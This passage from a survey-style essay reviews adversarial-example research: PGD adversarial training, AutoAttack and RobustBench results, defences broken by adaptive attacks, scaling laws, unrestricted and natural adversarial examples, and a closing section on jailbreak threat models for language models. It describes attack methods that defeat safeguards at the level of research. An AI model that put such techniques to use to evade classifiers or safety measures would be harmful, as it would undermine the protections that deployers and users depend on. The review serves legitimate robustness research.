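Nearly all of the gain came from adversarial training. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an early version in 2014, with an attack that took a single step. Aleksander Madry and colleagues used a stronger attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) and wrote the task as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

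Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and the loss $L$ is high when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most on one picture. In the outer minimum, the defender finds the parameters that make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a small random change and repeats

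$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big).$$

Each step uses the gradient to move every value in the picture by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. Clipping then limits each value's total change to 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) take ten such steps with $\alpha=2/255$, then adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. By their count, each round of training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

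A network trained against ten-step PGD can lower its training loss by becoming robust, or by making its gradients so misleading that the attack fails to find adversarial examples. The loss falls in both cases, so the final test needs different attacks.

### A common test

Before 2020, each group tested its defence with attacks it chose and tuned itself. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein's AutoAttack replaced these with a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Three use the classifier's gradients. The fourth changes random squares of the picture and keeps the changes that help the attack, so it can work even where gradients are useless. The classifier fails on a picture if any of the four attacks succeeds.

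RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every network it lists, which made scores from different groups comparable for the first time. Of the 98 defences on its CIFAR-10 list, four score below 2%, and two of those four had appeared at leading conferences.

AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence, so RobustBench excludes networks that use randomness, have mostly zero gradients or run an optimisation on each input. These features can block standard attacks without making the network robust. RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit better attacks and, next to the AutoAttack score, records the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

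The table shows how the record rose for pixel changes of up to 8/255. The last row is from a paper, and the others are RobustBench's best-known figures.

| Date | What was new | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Multi-step adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | A larger network, with extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
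| 2023 | 50 million synthetic pictures | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| April 2025 | A vision transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The record rose by about 22 points in the first three years and by about nine in the next four and a half. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported the latest figure in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, using a type of network that had previously done poorly on small datasets. They ran AutoAttack themselves. As of April 2026, RobustBench did not list their network and still had the 73.71% entry in first place.

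Much of the progress comes from training on more images. Wu and colleagues trained one of their smaller networks on only the real images in CIFAR-10, and it reached 56.85% accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack. The same design reached 73.77% when trained on a mixture that was 90% synthetic. This supports the view that much of the vulnerability is due to too little training data.

The more robust networks are less accurate on unattacked pictures, which matters for the usefulness requirement U. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the networks on RobustBench with ones trained only for ordinary accuracy. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets 99.5% of unattacked pictures right, while the ten most robust networks on the list average 93.65%, so they make almost 13 times as many errors on these pictures. If U were set at 97%, none of the networks in the table would qualify.

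### Records that did not last

MeanSparse, an add-on from 2024, flattens small variations in a network's internal values, on the theory that attacks depend on them. With MeanSparse added, the 73.71% network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would still be the record if it had held up. RobustBench then tested it with an attack that ignores the flattening step when computing gradients, a technique Athalye and colleagues had used in 2018. The score fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. The same thing happened with MeanSparse on a second CIFAR-10 network and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Bunzel still gives the uncorrected 75.28% as the top score in 2026.

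*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) made a bigger claim, and its figures later fell much further. It reported about 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and about 78% with a little of it. The network takes four versions of each picture as input at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise and small shifts. It also makes a prediction from each of several internal layers. An attack that changes the final layer's prediction from "dog" to "car" often leaves the predictions from earlier layers unchanged, so the network combines them all with a voting rule that stops one confident layer from outweighing the rest.

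Attacks on the network produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, which made the evidence look unusually good. But a re-evaluation from the same year, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), found that the randomness and the voting rule were hiding the useful gradients. Using attacks tailored to the defence, as Tramèr and colleagues had recommended, it cut the robust accuracy of the version without adversarial training from 61.8% to 10.9%, measured on 100 test pictures. The paper's first version had reported a lower figure, but that attack exceeded the 8/255 limit. The re-evaluation did not cover the 78% network, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released.

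A drop from 61.8% to 10.9% is far too large to be due to the small sample. It is also a reason to treat any sudden jump in reported robustness as provisional until outsiders have attacked the network, especially if the defence uses randomness. The scores of adversarially trained networks have fallen much less under further attack. For most of these networks, RobustBench's best-known score is within 0.1 percentage points of the AutoAttack score.

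### What anyone can prove

These scores are all upper bounds on robust accuracy, whereas certification gives a lower bound. One method starts from the range each pixel could take within the limit and works out, layer by layer, the range each internal value could take. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case, no attack within the limit can succeed. These ranges widen with every layer, so the network needs special training to keep them narrow. The certified network on RobustBench's list, from 2020, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2022), Bohang Zhang and colleagues raised the proven figure to 40.06% with a network built from distance calculations.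 That is still more than 30 points below what the best uncertified networks achieve against known attacks.

### Would more computation be enough?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more pictures could close the remaining gap. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict performance from the size of the network and of its training set. If the synthetic pictures were statistically identical to real ones, the loss under attack would be

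$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink slowly. Halving the first takes a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many pictures. The 0.48 remains however large both become.

A straight line fitted to their results converts loss into accuracy:

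$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L.$$

Setting $L$ to 0.48 gives 89.8%, which is the predicted plateau near 90%.

According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for its training set, so Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third the size on more pictures. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their largest run trained a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic pictures, and set the record of 73.71%.

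Getting close to the plateau this way looks hopeless. The record training run took a little over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human performance is also near 90%, and that matching it would take about $10^{30}$ operations even with an unlimited supply of perfect training images. That would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024.

For more modest goals, better image generators would help far more than extra chips. Based on the published constants, reaching 80% would take roughly $6\times10^{21}$ operations with perfect synthetic images, about four times as many as the record run. With images from the best generator in the study, it would take about a thousand times more, and the plateau would drop to about 84%. These scores are against 40-step PGD and run about a point higher than scores against AutoAttack.

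The 90% plateau is much less certain than the record because it lies well outside the range of the data, in which no network scored above about 75%. A second formula, which fitted more of the training runs, has a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, and the same conversion gives a plateau of about 87%. Both formulas describe one training method and one family of networks, so they cannot establish Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that "perfect robustness is impossible" for methods nobody has tried. Their better argument comes from looking at the attacked pictures.

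### When the attack changes what the picture shows

The record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of those pictures, and the three people then labelled the originals. On average, the people got about 64% of the attacked pictures right and did about 25% better on the originals. Assuming the people and GPT-4 would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46% for the people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

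The study counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four people identified it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 were invalid. Some had become too unclear to recognise. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the picture now seemed to show something else. One photograph of a horse ended up looking like a dog, though no pixel value had changed by more than 8/255. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so a few well-placed changes can alter the apparent shape of a head.

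The match between the 90% plateau and the 90% human score may be partly luck, so it doesn't reliably confirm either figure. The human score depends on which network the attack targeted. An attack on an undefended network usually adds what looks like faint noise, and people would have little trouble classifying the result. The study also tested only three people, all from the team. Even so, a single clear example shows that the 8/255 ball around a photograph can contain a picture of something else.

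This conflicts with the argument of Yang and colleagues that the wide gaps between classes allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They measured those gaps only between photographs in the dataset, which doesn't include the horse image altered to look like a dog. The benchmark would count "horse" as the correct label for that image, although everyone who looked at it saw a dog.

The definition of an error determines whether the attack on the horse succeeded. Dimitrios Diochnos, Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody distinguished three definitions in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018). Here $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ is the attacked one, $f$ is the classifier and $c$ is the correct label. Suppose the classifier labelled the original correctly, and $x'$ now shows a dog.

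| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Classifier answers "dog" | Classifier answers "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | $f(x')\neq f(x)$ | attack succeeds | attack fails |
| Corrupted instance | $f(x')\neq c(x)$ | attack succeeds | attack fails |
| Error region | $f(x')\neq c(x')$ | attack fails | attack succeeds |

Only the error-region definition, which Diochnos and colleagues recommend, uses the correct label of the picture that the classifier receives. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to look at every attacked picture. Gilmer and colleagues could use it for their two spheres because they knew the correct label of every point. RobustBench uses the corrupted-instance definition, which needs only the labels that came with the test set. The definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original picture and no permitted change alters what the picture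 shows. They give different results for Dai and Gifford's visible parachute, which changes the prediction without causing an error.

Another 2020 paper led by Florian Tramèr, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that classifiers can also be too invariant, meaning that they keep the same answer when the correct label changes. The usual adversarial examples exploit excessive sensitivity, where the answer changes but the correct label does not. Tramèr, Jens Behrmann and colleagues altered handwritten digits just enough for people to read them as different digits, while staying within distances at which some networks had been trained, or even proven, to keep their answers. The networks kept their original answers, which were wrong for the altered digits.

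A certified network gives the same label to every image in a ball, which is the set of images within a fixed distance of a given picture. If the ball contains both a horse and a dog, the network must mislabel at least one of them. Greater robustness at that distance therefore means more errors in which the label stays the same although the object has changed. Avoiding these errors requires a smaller ball around such pictures, or a perturbation set that excludes changes to what the picture shows.

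Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid pictures from the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. This correction is an improvement, but it may raise the network's score too much. AutoAttack saves only one successful picture from each ball, and the same ball may contain another that fools the network and still looks like a horse. Removing the test picture would then discard a genuine failure. The list of invalid pictures also came from attacks on one network, and attacks on another would produce a different list. A better success criterion would require the attacker to find a picture that the network gets wrong but people still label as before.

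Most of the gap remains after this correction. People correctly labeled most of the pictures that fooled the network, and 1,902 of the 2,629 passed the validity test. Changes of meaning could explain why networks can't score 100%, but not why the best ones stop near 75%.

### Can small changes fool people?

If human vision also had this weakness, that would be some evidence that the weakness is inherent. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to fool several networks at once and showed them to people very briefly. People's accuracy fell, but Bartoldson and colleagues note in their review of the study that the changes generally didn't reduce accuracy when people had enough time. One reading is that people have some of the same weaknesses as image classifiers at first glance and correct for them when they look longer.

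In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues looked for a subtler effect. They showed people two altered versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, when neither looked much like one. More often than chance, people chose the version altered to make networks answer "cat". This establishes that the changes influence human judgment, but not that anyone would mistake the picture for a cat, so the attack would fail by the criterion used for image classifiers.

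Guy Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that small changes to high-resolution photographs could alter what people saw, and that the effect was stronger when the changes were designed to fool robust, adversarially trained networks rather than ordinary ones. Some people could not work out the original category even with extra time. But it is not clear that these people made a mistake. If an altered photograph of a horse looks like a dog to everyone who studies it, then "dog" is arguably its correct label. Elsayed showed images only briefly, which avoids this problem because people's hurried answers can be checked against their unhurried ones.

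None of these experiments tested people as severely as AutoAttack tests a network. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so the attackers computed their changes on artificial networks and hoped they would also work on people. An attacker with full access to a brain might do much better. The human scores are therefore upper bounds on robustness, as the networks' scores are, but probably looser ones.

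The studies weaken the argument, used by Pal and colleagues, that people's robustness shows that a robust classifier is possible. People's robustness is imperfect, and nobody has measured its limits. But the evidence for inherent vulnerability is weaker still. It consists of errors people made when hurried, slight biases, and pictures whose content really changed, all from one visual system that may share some useful features with artificial networks. People could still see what was in most of the attacked pictures that the record network got wrong, so those pictures still contained the information needed for the right answer.

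## What changes when the attacker may use any image?

An attacker restricted to pixel changes of at most 8/255 must start from an image someone else chose and can barely alter it. Few people who attack real systems face that restriction. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examined real products to see what limits attackers do face, and sorted those limits into five kinds.

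| Limit | What the attacker may submit | Real-world case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given picture, altered in ways nobody can see | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given picture, altered in any way that keeps its content | Pirates crop or re-film a pay-per-view boxing match so that a copyright filter misses it |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | Someone banned from a site wears a disguise to get past face-recognition cameras while guards look on |
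| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | A spammer builds an image that delivers an advertisement and evades the filter |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Attackers often gain from being subtle, but in every product that Gilmer and colleagues considered, an attacker who couldn't make an invisible change could make a visible one or start from a different image. For example, people who watch pirated video want the pirates to succeed, so they will tolerate a bad crop.

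More than fifty papers on defences had nonetheless assumed something close to the first row, using an $L_p$ ball to represent changes nobody can see, and many of them cited security as the reason. Gilmer and colleagues examined the attack scenarios usually given as motivation and found none of them convincing. An attacker who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign could compute a subtle pattern of stickers, but knocking the sign over is easier and works on every car. The ball is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet it can change pixel values by nearly the full range wherever a dark edge meets a light background.

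They also attacked the best-defended MNIST network of the time, which Madry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel. Their attack could change anything in the image except the digit's strokes and a small margin around them. Anyone could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which required no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the image at a random angle. Half the time, it caused an error within six tries.

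Carlini and colleagues replied in 2019. (Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers.) They granted that the $L_p$ threat model is "highly limited" and doesn't match real threats, but argued that a model which fails under it will almost certainly fail under a realistic one. Croce and colleagues make the same point when they call $L_p$ robustness "necessary but not sufficient". The argument works if the realistic attacker can do everything the $L_p$ attacker can, and more. A spammer who writes the image file can, but a man in front of a face-recognition camera cannot set the brightness of each pixel. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends research on $L_p$ balls, but concedes that, for this reason, the threat model is too weak in one way and too strong in another. So robustness to small changes is necessary against attackers who control the whole file, but may not be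 necessary against others.

### Turning and shifting the picture

A semantic adversarial example is an input changed in a way people can see and describe, while its correct label stays the same. Rotation is about the simplest case. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the picture's width. Only three numbers describe any such change (the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift), so they could search the possibilities almost exhaustively. They tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, for 775 versions of each picture, and counted a picture as correct only if the network classified all 775 correctly.

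| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, unaltered pictures | 99% | 93% | 76% |
| One random version | 94% | 61% | 63% |
| Worst of ten random versions | 73% | 20% | 48% |
| Worst of 775 versions | 26% | 3% | 31% |
| Best defence, worst of 775 versions | 98% | 82% | 56% |

Trying ten random rotations and shifts cut the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20%. An attack that followed the gradient for 200 steps only reduced it to 63%, because the network's error has many small peaks as the angle and shift vary, and the search gets stuck on one of them. For pixel changes, by contrast, the strongest attacks use gradients. Anyone who tested this network with gradients alone would have thought it fairly robust.

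The corners cut off by rotation don't explain the result either. When Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around each picture so that nothing was cut off, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy still fell to about 7%.

The defence in the last row trains the network on the worst of ten random versions of each picture. In use, the network classifies several randomly turned and shifted copies, and the defence takes a vote among the results. On CIFAR-10 the defended network scored 93% on unaltered pictures, slightly more than the ordinary one, whereas adversarial training against pixel changes lowers accuracy. Randomness is also less worrying here than in the defences that failed, because the exhaustive attack uses no gradients that randomness could hide. But that attack tried angles two degrees apart, and a finer search might find more errors.

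Higher accuracy on unaltered pictures did little to help. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) ran the same attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy fell from 95.7% on unaltered pictures to 5.9% under the attack.

### Pictures made from scratch

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) dropped the requirement that the attacker start from an existing image. It defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people can recognise and the classifier gets wrong. Examples made by small changes are a subset of these.

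They first trained a generator like the one in Fawzi and colleagues' theorem, except that it also takes a label, such as "3", and produces a picture to match. The attacker then adjusts the generator's random numbers until the target classifier gives the picture a different label. The search also favors pictures that a second classifier still labels as a 3, and it keeps the numbers near their random starting values so that the pictures vary. Five online workers then label each picture, and the majority decides what it shows.

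Two of the targets were MNIST classifiers with certificates. For the stronger one, the certificate proved that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could cause errors on at most 5.8% of digits. Song and colleagues report that their attack succeeded 88.8% of the time against this classifier and 86.6% against the other. When the target labels were chosen in advance, the same method succeeded 85.2% of the time against Madry and colleagues' network, compared with 10.4% for the best small-change attack.

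However, the 88.8% and the 5.8% have different denominators. The certificate's 5.8% is a share of given digits. The 88.8% is a share of the pictures that had already fooled Song and colleagues' classifier, counting those that people recognised as the intended digit, so it mainly measures how good the generator is. The experiment does show that many such pictures exist and that a search finds them. As the paper points out, this doesn't break the certificate, because the certificate doesn't cover such pictures.

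The pictures were also much less likely to fool networks they were not made for. An ordinary network of a different design correctly labelled 92.7% of the valid pictures that fooled Madry and colleagues' network. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) found that ordinary adversarial training quickly stops the attack, because the generator stays fixed while the classifier learns. It then described a generator that trains against the classifier, and the same defence did not stop it.

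Newer attacks replace the generator with a diffusion model, which builds a picture by removing noise in many small steps, and steer those steps towards pictures that a classifier gets wrong. *AdvDiff* (2023) was very successful against a classifier the attacker knew, but its pictures transferred poorly to other classifiers, and a change that improved transfer made them look worse. *NatADiff* (2025) transferred better. Its pictures fooled other classifiers more often than those made by PGD and AutoAttack, the standard small-change attacks, which came last in the comparison. This is probably because small-change examples lie in small regions near a photograph, and the location of those regions varies between network designs. *IDATA* (2026) drops the limit on pixel changes for much the same reason. An attacker who cannot see inside the target therefore has a practical reason to use the larger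 set of images.

A larger set doesn't guarantee success, though. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) tested many ImageNet networks with attacks computed on other networks. Adversarially trained networks hardly suffered from small pixel changes and lost a great deal of accuracy to the unrestricted attack, but one very large network, EfficientNet-L2, kept 86%. (This attack alters an existing photograph without a fixed limit on distance. "Unrestricted" covers that as well as pictures made from nothing.)

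Some attackers have to place a physical object in front of a camera. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues printed a round patch that made a classifier output "toaster" when the patch was placed beside a banana. Such a patch is conspicuous, and the attacker doesn't need to know what else will be in the scene. Other researchers made spectacle frames that cause face-recognition systems to misidentify the wearer. The stop-sign objection applies to many such cases, because an attacker who is free to put a sticker on a sign could also cover it with a bag, and one who must get past a guard as well as a camera would prefer a disguise that works on both.

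### Real photographs that networks get wrong

An attacker may be able to use an existing image instead of making one. A natural adversarial example is a real, unaltered input that someone selected because a model gets it wrong. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 of them in a test called ImageNet-A. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that nobody should confuse, leaving out pairs like the Norwich terrier and the Norfolk terrier, and downloaded photographs of each from public websites.

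For dragonflies, for example, they began with 81,413 photographs. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ten crops of each photograph and kept it only if both networks got every crop wrong and gave the right answer less than 15% confidence. That left 8,925. A further filter, which kept any one kind of mistake from dominating, cut these to 1,452, from which graduate students picked 80 clear pictures.

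A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on the finished ImageNet-A test. Ordinary classifiers get about 90% or more on standard photographs of the same classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy on ImageNet-A at roughly 90%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy slightly, to 1.68%. Training on ten times as many photographs raised it to 11.4%, and the best network in the study, a vision transformer, reached 28.2%. Some errors came from relying on the background. The networks tended to predict "hummingbird" for images containing a hummingbird feeder and "shovel" for images containing snow.

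The 2% results from how the pictures were selected, so it is a poor measure of how often ResNet-50 fails. The first filter kept 11% of the dragonflies, and some of those were probably bad photographs or had the wrong label. It is more telling that networks which played no part in the selection failed on the same pictures. But better networks have since passed the test. In 2022 Google's CoCa, which learned from a huge set of images paired with text, scored 90.2%, about the human level. Somebody can still assemble a new test from the mistakes a model makes, as long as it makes some.

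### The same thing in 2026

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this with current language models, most of which now accept pictures as well as text. Their 544 questions are short and need no expertise. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a pictured table have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

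As with ImageNet-A, only questions that some model had got wrong were included. At least one of five models had to answer each original question incorrectly at least once in four tries, and at least one of seven models had to do the same for each variant. Four people then tried each original without a calculator or search engine, and the original and its variants were kept only if at least three people answered the original correctly.

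Kelly and colleagues then tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after the team had finished collecting questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The team also set a stricter standard, under which a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each. The five averaged 86% on that measure. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

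Some drop in the score is inevitable when all 16 answers in a family have to be right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, its single-try score of 97.8% would predict that it passes only 70% of families. It did much better than that because its errors are concentrated in a few questions. Accepting any correct answer in four tries raises its score by only 0.1 points, to 97.9%, so it got about 11 of the 544 questions wrong nearly every time. Such consistent errors are better than random ones for an ordinary user, but they are also more useful to an attacker, who can reproduce them on demand.

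About 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models were errors of visual perception, although only 58% of the questions include a picture. The most common visual error was misjudging a position, direction or path, followed by miscounting. A language model sorted the errors by cause, and a second assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. Extra reasoning helped little with visual errors. When Kelly and colleagues turned down the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only three on vision. The models also share some weaknesses. On one variant of a spatial question, 15 of the 18 failed, though they had little trouble with the other three questions in the family.

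People got 90.8% of the original questions right, a lower score than the best models. The comparison is rough because the questions were filtered based on earlier models' failures and people's successes. Still, the questions are easy, and anyone who calls a model vulnerable for missing some of them has to say the same of people.

### Does robustness to one kind of change carry over?

Training a network to resist pixel changes mostly doesn't protect it from rotations and shifts. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a network trained this way had 6% accuracy on rotated and shifted images, compared with 3% for an ordinary network. On MNIST, the same kind of training reduced accuracy from 26% to 1%.

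Tramèr and Boneh asked whether one network could resist several kinds of change at once, and began with a made-up task in which it cannot. They measured some of the changes by $L_1$ distance, the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the values. Each input in the task has one strong clue, which is usually +1 for the first class and −1 for the second, and many weak ones. If there are 10,000 weak clues, each averaging +0.03 or −0.03 with random noise about 30 times as large, their sum averages +300 or −300 with a typical error of 100, so it gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

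An $L_\infty$ attacker who can move every value by 0.06 turns the sum from +300 into −300 but barely changes the strong clue. An $L_1$ attacker whose changes may total at most 2 can flip the strong clue but moves the sum by only 2. A classifier is therefore safe from the first attacker if it relies on the strong clue, and from the second if it relies on the sum. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task does better than a coin toss when its errors under the two attacks are averaged. They proved nearly the same result for pixel changes combined with rotations and shifts.

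The two kinds of robustness conflicted less on real pictures than on the made-up task. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against pixel changes of up to 4/255 scored 71.0% under that attack. When the attacker could choose either a pixel change or a rotation and shift for each picture, it scored 8.7%. Training on whichever attack was worse for each picture raised this to 65.7%. Without any conflict, the most to expect would have been 71.0%, so the conflict lowered accuracy by about five points. The jointly trained network made no errors on its training pictures, so the shortfall appeared only on new ones. It therefore looks more like the result of too little data than like the conflict in the made-up task, which no amount of data would remove.

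The attacker can still use an attack that isn't on the list. Tramèr and Boneh tested a network that had trained on rotations and pixel changes, but not on combinations of the two. Its accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% when they tried mixtures, such as half the permitted rotation with half the permitted pixel change.

For this reason Gilmer and colleagues recommended testing defences on kinds of change that the defender didn't train on. Max Kaufmann and colleagues later built such a test, ImageNet-UA, from eighteen attacks outside the $L_p$ balls. They found that the usual robustness scores don't measure how well a network resists attacks it wasn't trained on. A high score on RobustBench is therefore good evidence that a network resists the one set of perturbations it was tested on, but weak evidence that it resists most others.

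### When "vulnerable" means "imperfect"

Let $E$ be the set of inputs that a model gets wrong, and $A$ the set that the attacker may submit. A successful attack exists exactly when the two sets overlap. Widening $A$ can create an overlap even if $E$ stays the same, so an attack that succeeds only with the wider set need not reveal a deeper weakness in the model.

1. Suppose we enlarge $A$ to a set $A'$ that contains it. Any input that worked before still works, so a model that was vulnerable stays vulnerable. A model that was safe may stop being safe.
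2. Now let $A$ grow until it contains every input that has a correct answer. All of $E$ lies inside it, so a successful attack exists whenever the model makes at least one mistake anywhere.
3. Under that threat model, "every useful model is vulnerable" says the same as "no useful model is perfect".

Step 2 uses Song and colleagues' definition, and hardly anyone would dispute the claim in step 3 for photographs. The claim has some content, since the network that made no errors on the two concentric spheres would refute it for that toy problem. But it does not involve attackers, and it was just as true of image classifiers in 2012, before anyone had fooled one with an invisible change.

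The argument's first step is about which attacks exist, not which ones an attacker finds. An attacker who searches the larger set badly may find fewer errors there, as happened with gradients and rotations. Gilmer and colleagues treat it as a sign of poor testing when a defence seems to work better against a stronger attacker. The argument also needs the error-region definition, which judges each answer by what the submitted picture shows.

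Restricting the attacker to a smaller set of images therefore makes a claim of vulnerability stronger and a claim of robustness weaker. Classifier errors within 8/255 of an ordinary photograph are more surprising than errors somewhere among all photographs, even though few real attackers would keep to that limit.

### Can a rate, a cost or a harm condition rescue the claim?

Someone who wants to keep the widest set could also require a minimum success rate, but the effect depends on what the rate counts. Suppose it counts test pictures, as robust accuracy does, and the attacker may replace each photograph of an apple with any other photograph of an apple. One misclassified apple photograph then makes the model fail on all of them. A model with a single error in every class therefore scores 0% robust accuracy, the same as a model that is always wrong. If the rate instead counts pictures drawn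 at random from a fixed source, it is well defined, but it is just the ordinary error rate.

A rate does help when it counts different goals. In their targeted attacks, Song and colleagues tried to make the network misread each digit as every other digit, such as a 7 as a 1. That makes 90 goals, and an image that achieves one achieves none of the other 89. The claim that an attacker can achieve at least half of these goals could easily be false of a good classifier.

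Limiting the number of images an attacker may try makes it possible to distinguish between networks that all make some errors. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench misclassify about 6.35% of ordinary pictures, so this takes 16 tries on average. Against the best ordinary classifier, which misclassifies 0.5%, it takes 200. This reverses the usual ranking, since the networks that best resist small changes are easier to beat this way than the best ordinary classifier.

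Goodfellow disagreed with part of this in the paper he co-wrote with Gilmer. He thought the number of errors matters less to security than whether they are easy to find, whether many models share them, and whether an attacker can repeat them. For example, graduate students spent months assembling ImageNet-A and its companion test, but now anyone can download 7,500 images already known to cause errors. A budget therefore has to specify whether the attacker may use mistakes that others have already found. It should also specify whether the defender may retrain the model in the meantime, as is constantly done with spam filters.

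A harm condition shrinks $E$ to the errors that do damage, and how much this helps depends on the product. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures, including one of a traffic cone, that had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that reports whether a photograph contains a hot dog. The app makes many mistakes, but probably none are harmful, so the claim "an attacker can cause harm" would be false of it. The condition also has to require that the model's error causes the harm. Otherwise the toppled stop sign would count as an attack on the car's classifier, even though the classifier may have worked perfectly.

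For a malware detector, though, almost every missed file is potentially harmful, so the harm condition excludes very little and "vulnerable" again comes close to meaning "imperfect". A useful detector then differs from a useless one only in how hard it is to evade. Companies already deploy detectors assuming that a determined attacker can get past them, and rely on them where few attackers would find it worth the effort.

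## What limits the attacker when the target is a language model?

Someone attacking a language model can usually type anything, so the perturbation set A is as wide as it can get. "Every useful model is vulnerable" may then mean only that no model is perfect. To mean more than that, the claim has to specify the attack budget B and the success criterion S.

### Why nobody draws a ball around a request

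In image classification, the right answer depends on the input. An attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog has achieved nothing if the classifier then answers "dog", so researchers needed a way to ensure that the altered picture still showed a cat. Limiting attackers to small pixel changes did this fairly well. Jailbreaks need no such limit, because a developer who forbids working instructions for a bomb forbids them whatever the user typed. The instructions do as much damage when a user gets them with a ten-page story as when a user gets them by changing two letters of a request.

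Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this contrast part of a wider argument that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on classifiers. (They also hold that worst-case security has barely improved, which others dispute.)

Successful attacks on language models are hard to define, partly because "harmful" has no formal meaning. It is also unclear which attacks are valid. If a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, few people would call the result a jailbreak, since the user already had the text. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model. That would be pointless against a classifier, because anyone can train a classifier to be wrong, but it makes sense for an attacker who wants information the model contains.

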